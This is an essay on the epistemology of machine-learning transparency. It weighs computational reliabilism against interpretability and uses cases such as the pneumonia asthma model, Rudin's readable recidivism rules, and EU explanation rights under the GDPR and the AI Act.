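Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, defend a view they call computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, a scientist may believe the results of a large simulation if the simulation is reliable, even though nobody can check every step.

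Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence for reliability. Scientists can verify that a program solves its equations correctly and validate its output against measurements. They can check whether differently built models agree, which is called robustness analysis. They can look at how well the same methods have worked before. They can also draw on expert judgement, though Durán and Formanek consider it weak evidence by itself.

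Goldman's theory does not require a person to know why a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher who relies on a verification procedure must be able to give reasons for trusting it. Those reasons depend on other procedures, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends.

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) extends the view to machine learning and makes clear that accuracy is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people with criminal convictions from people without. Its AUC was 0.954, which means that, given one random photograph from each group, it would rate the convicted person's as more likely to be a criminal's about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found a real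 difference between the two sets of photographs.

Durán argues that nobody should believe the verdicts of a network that judged from people's faces whether they were criminals, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to research on either. He also thinks transparency would not have helped, since knowing which facial traits produced a verdict doesn't justify believing it.

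But knowing the traits did help critics. Wu and Zhang had reported that the shape of the mouth was important. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington pointed out that the people without convictions seemed to be smiling slightly, and that their photographs came from different sources than those of the convicted people. The network may have been detecting smiles. More photographs from the same sources would have had the same flaw, so testing the network's accuracy on them would not have exposed it. Durán concedes in a footnote that a supporter of post hoc explanations could use them to argue that the network ignored scientifically relevant features.

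### Krishnan's objection and Creel's two reasons

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as preventing discrimination or justifying a decision. She thinks they should focus on that aim and treat interpretability as only one possible way to achieve it. For example, an auditor who suspects a lender of discrimination can compare approval rates without examining how the model works.

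This is good advice for people who know what to look for. Creel's two reasons for wanting transparency apply to other situations. One is that scientists often want an explanation for its own sake. AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, solved a problem that had been open for half a century. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that scientists have learned a lot from it about which shapes proteins have, but not why proteins fold into those shapes. Making the predictions more accurate would not reveal the mechanism.

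Creel's other reason is that transparency helps people find artifacts, which are unexpected by her definition. Auditors can only compare the groups they think to compare, but someone who sees that a network depends on the shape of the mouth can suspect a problem without first having a theory about smiles.

An explanation can also help people predict when a reliable method will stop working. Boge and Mosig give the example of scurvy. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured it, and the British navy later gave every sailor a daily ration. Yet the remedy kept failing for more than a century, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper tubes or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. No one could explain all of these failures until chemists identified vitamin C. The navy had evidence only for fresh lemons, as a reliabilist can point out, but it didn't know that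 freshness mattered.

### When there is nothing to check against

Scientists cannot yet check a forecast of the climate in 2100 against the outcome, and a lender cannot see whether the people it refused would have repaid. In such cases, validation is the hardest of Durán and Formanek's four sources to obtain, so we have to rely more on the others.

Robustness analysis helps only if the models don't share a mistake. The Dark Energy Survey's two pipelines could have shared one because both used the same fitting formula.

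Verification is stronger, but it usually requires someone to examine the program. Computational reliabilism therefore removes less of the need for transparency than it seems to. It lets a doctor rely on engineers who have structural transparency, much as she relies on the people who calibrate an X-ray machine.

Engineers can verify less of a neural network. Durán and Formanek define verification as checking that a program accurately represents a mathematical model and its solution. Engineers can verify the training procedure in this sense, but they have nothing to compare the learned rule with, because nobody wrote down beforehand what it should be.

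Their confidence must then depend on how closely new cases resemble those in which someone has checked the network's answers. This resemblance is easy to overestimate. Durán describes Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the United States, but when hospitals tried it in South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. He concludes that a system may be reliable only locally. The mismatch shows that the system's success in one country was poor evidence of how it would perform in another, though it doesn't prove that the local doctors were right.

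When there is no check on a model's decisions, people can sometimes create one. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse and see how many repay. This costs money, but it tests the refusals directly, which no explanation of the model can do.

### Finding faults

The best-known case for looking inside a model comes from medicine. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. But a model made of readable rules, trained on the same data, had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk.

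The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they decided not to use the network on patients because they could not tell what similar problems they had missed.

A test on new records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger. Suppose that 5% of the patients with asthma died in intensive care and that 20% would have died at home. A model that predicts 5% will match the new records. If doctors use the prediction to send these patients home, four times as many will die. To see the problem, someone has to know that the model predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma, which is functional transparency. They also have to know how hospitals treated the patients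 in the data, which belongs to run transparency.

Durán describes this case as one where a statistically accurate model seemed unreliable to physicians, who had assumed that it compared patients receiving the same care. He counts scrutiny by the relevant community as an indicator of reliability. But physicians could object to the asthma rule only because someone had been able to read it.

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a readable model. It adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a limited number of terms for pairs of features, and it was at least as accurate as a random forest. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with others, such as a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain. Because each feature has its own curve, doctors can see a suspicious one and remove or redraw it.

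But removing the asthma term would not make the model right about asthma. The records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care, so doctors cannot use them to estimate how many would die at home. The readable model lets doctors discover that this information is missing, but they would have to get it elsewhere.

### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use inherently interpretable models instead. She denies that this usually reduces accuracy, at least where the data consist of meaningful features such as age or number of arrests. One of her examples is a short list of rules that predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reports that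 the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that can use more than a hundred pieces of information.

A defendant can check the three rules against their own record. Rudin notes that typing errors in COMPAS's input data have affected decisions about people's freedom, and such errors are much harder to find among a hundred entries.

Rudin also argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the original model, making the original unnecessary. This argument holds for complete explanations. If "approve applicants with exactly one yes" describes a lender's network perfectly, the lender should use that rule and discard the network. But an explanation can be true without being complete. "This model approves everyone with no debt and ten years at one address" may hold in every case and still leave most of the model undescribed.

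Other objections concern how far her argument extends. Photographs and ordinary prose do not come as a short list of meaningful features. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, but people still have to work out what makes two parts similar. Lipton argued that even a linear model is hard to interpret if it has many features or if engineers have processed them heavily. A readable model makes it possible to find faults, but people may still miss them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw the formula of a readable model for apartment prices were worse at correcting its large errors.

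Readable rules also do not provide run transparency. A defendant can read all three rules without learning whether skewed policing has inflated the number of prior offences, the problem Creel raised about recidivism scores.

For tabular data like a lender's, Rudin's proposal still seems a sensible place to start. A lender can train both a readable model and a black box, then compare their accuracy. If the readable model is as accurate or nearly so, the lender doesn't need post hoc explanations that may be unfaithful.

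### Contesting a decision

Someone who wants to challenge a loan refusal needs to know which information the lender used, in case it is wrong, and how it affected the decision, in case the rule is unfair or the lender misapplied it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2025, the EU's highest court explained what this means.

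The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her the information she was entitled to, and a second court asked what it had to provide.

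According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. If the firm considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

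This requires more than an American lender's letter, which need not describe how a factor counted against the applicant. In Creel's terms, the customer is entitled to some functional transparency and to some run transparency about her own data. The words "actually applied" also seem to require a faithful explanation. Schuster and Boge (2025) similarly think that trustworthy explanations should reflect the processes that the predictions are based on. A list of scores from LIME might not meet that requirement. A counterfactual that the firm has checked by rerunning the model would at least be true of the model, though it might describe only one of many possible changes.

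Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever used the system to make the decision must provide the explanation. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, Article 86 also covers cases where a loan officer makes the final decision based on an AI system's output.

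This right, set out in Article 86, has formally applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that a recent amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left that date unchanged. But the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and for the uses listed in Annex III, these rules now apply from December 2, 2027. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect until then.

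Even after that date, the Act will cover a high-risk system already in use only if its design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A bank that keeps its present model unchanged might therefore never have to give explanations under Article 86, though it would still have duties under the GDPR.

Rights like these may still achieve little. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2016), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford described ten limitations of transparency as a way to hold algorithms accountable. One is that people may lack the power to act on what is disclosed. If an organisation reveals a harmful practice but nobody can make it stop, people may be no better off for knowing about it. They also warned that an organisation can hide important facts by disclosing them among many others, and that the ideal of transparency relies on individuals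 to find, interpret and act on information by themselves.

A refused applicant might learn that the lender overstated her debt but have no time to appeal and no other bank to try. The information is still useful, since she could not appeal effectively without it, but Ananny and Crawford's argument implies that lawmakers should judge a right to explanation by what happens afterwards. Lawmakers could ask how many people who receive explanations find errors, how many of those people get the decision changed, and whether the lender corrects the same error for everyone else. Experiments like Cau and Spano's can't answer these questions because the participants decide on other people's loan requests.

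Institutions can do some of this work better than individuals. A regulator can compare thousands of decisions, order a lender to supply its data and impose penalties. An applicant can't tell from her own letter, however clear, whether the lender treats her group differently.

### Deciding when to rely on a system

Reliabilism is most persuasive for someone deciding whether to accept a system's advice. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) argues that reliability gives doctors reason to trust a medical AI system's results and that more transparency is not always necessary. A doctor deciding whether to accept a diagnosis mainly needs to know how often the system is right about similar patients.

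She cannot learn that from an overall accuracy figure. Suppose a skin cancer network is right for 94% of 900 patients with lighter skin and 60% of 100 patients with darker skin. These figures are invented, but the melanoma network that Sullivan discusses has a similar problem. The network is right 846 times in the first group and 60 times in the second, so its overall accuracy is almost 91%. A doctor who knows only that number will trust the network too much for darker-skinned patients. A heatmap might not help either, because it could highlight the mole equally well in both groups.

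A form of run transparency would help her, namely knowing how this patient compares with the people in the training and test data. She doesn't need to know the network's algorithm. In the apartment experiment, too, a note about the unusual cases was enough to remove most of the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

A warning about darker-skinned patients works if it leads doctors to reject more of the wrong diagnoses without rejecting many more of the 60% that are right.

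### Learning about the world

Scientists who use a network to learn about nature need to know what it has learned from the data, but not necessarily how it stores or computes that information. Boge and Mosig therefore distinguish a narrow kind of explainable AI, which explains models, from a broad kind, which also helps to explain why the patterns a model found exist in the world. They argue that an explanation produced by the broad kind, like any other scientific explanation, has to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

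They use a measure of explanatory power from the philosophers Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger. For a hypothesis *H* and a new piece of evidence *E*, leaving out background knowledge, it is

power = [P(*H* given *E*) − P(*H* given not-*E*)] / [P(*H* given *E*) + P(*H* given not-*E*)]

The result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose two rival hypotheses are equally likely at first, and *E* has a 90% chance if the first is true and a 10% chance if the second is. Observing *E* raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9, and failing to observe it lowers the probability to 0.1, so the power is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. If *E* had a 90% chance under both hypotheses, observing it would change nothing and the power would be 0. Scientists should look for evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other.

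Boge and Mosig's examples show that an explanation can easily seem to have passed such a test when it hasn't been tested. Wagner and colleagues trained a network to recognise a type of tumour with defects in its DNA repair. Heatmaps showed that the network relied partly on regions containing mucus, which biologists already associated with these tumours, so its method looked sensible. But the biologists had used that same knowledge to interpret the heatmaps, so the match was not a new test of their theory.

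In a stronger example, from drug research, Feldmann and colleagues (2021) trained models to distinguish compounds that act on two particular targets in the body from compounds that act on only one. Shapley values suggested that, for some pairs of targets, the models relied on whether a compound contained a caffeine structure. The models also misclassified almost all of the few single-target compounds that contained this structure, which is further evidence that they relied on it.

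None of this established that caffeine causes a compound to act on both targets, since the molecules in the sample might have had some other feature in common. The researchers searched the literature and found a 2008 study of a different set of caffeine-based molecules, which also acted on both targets. This would have been surprising if the pattern had been peculiar to the original sample.

Boge and Mosig go too far in thinking this left only one reasonable explanation. A search for confirming studies can miss unpublished failures, and some compounds contain caffeine but act on only one target, so the caffeine structure is not enough to make a compound act on both. Boge and Mosig suggest that chemists could alter the caffeine part of a molecule and see whether it still acts on both targets, or compare a large, varied group of caffeine compounds with a control group.

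People can also learn from a network by practising what it does. Lisa Schut and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had taught four leading chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. To find these ideas, the researchers looked for directions in the network's activations that separated the lines of play it selected from those it rejected. They kept only those that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games.

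The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's choices in such positions, and finally looked for the best moves in new ones. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often at the end than at the start.

The study had only four participants, though, and no comparison group that studied other strong moves for the same length of time. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task. The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than a stated principle, so they may have acquired a skill they could not fully explain. A further test would be whether they win more often from such positions against strong opponents, which would show that they had learned something about chess as well as about AlphaZero.

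Each purpose therefore calls for its own form of transparency and its own check:

| Purpose | Form of transparency | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a coding error | Structural | Engineers find errors planted in the code, or separate programs agree after a correction |
| Finding a fault in what a model learned | Functional, plus run transparency about the data | The suspected fault causes errors in new cases, and they stop after a correction |
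| Contesting a decision | Run transparency about one's own data, plus functional transparency about how they counted | People find mistakes and get wrong decisions changed |
| Deciding when to rely on a system | Run transparency about how the case compares with tested ones | People reject more wrong advice without rejecting much more right advice |
| Learning about the world | Functional, about what the model learned | A new experiment that could have contradicted the explanation supports it |
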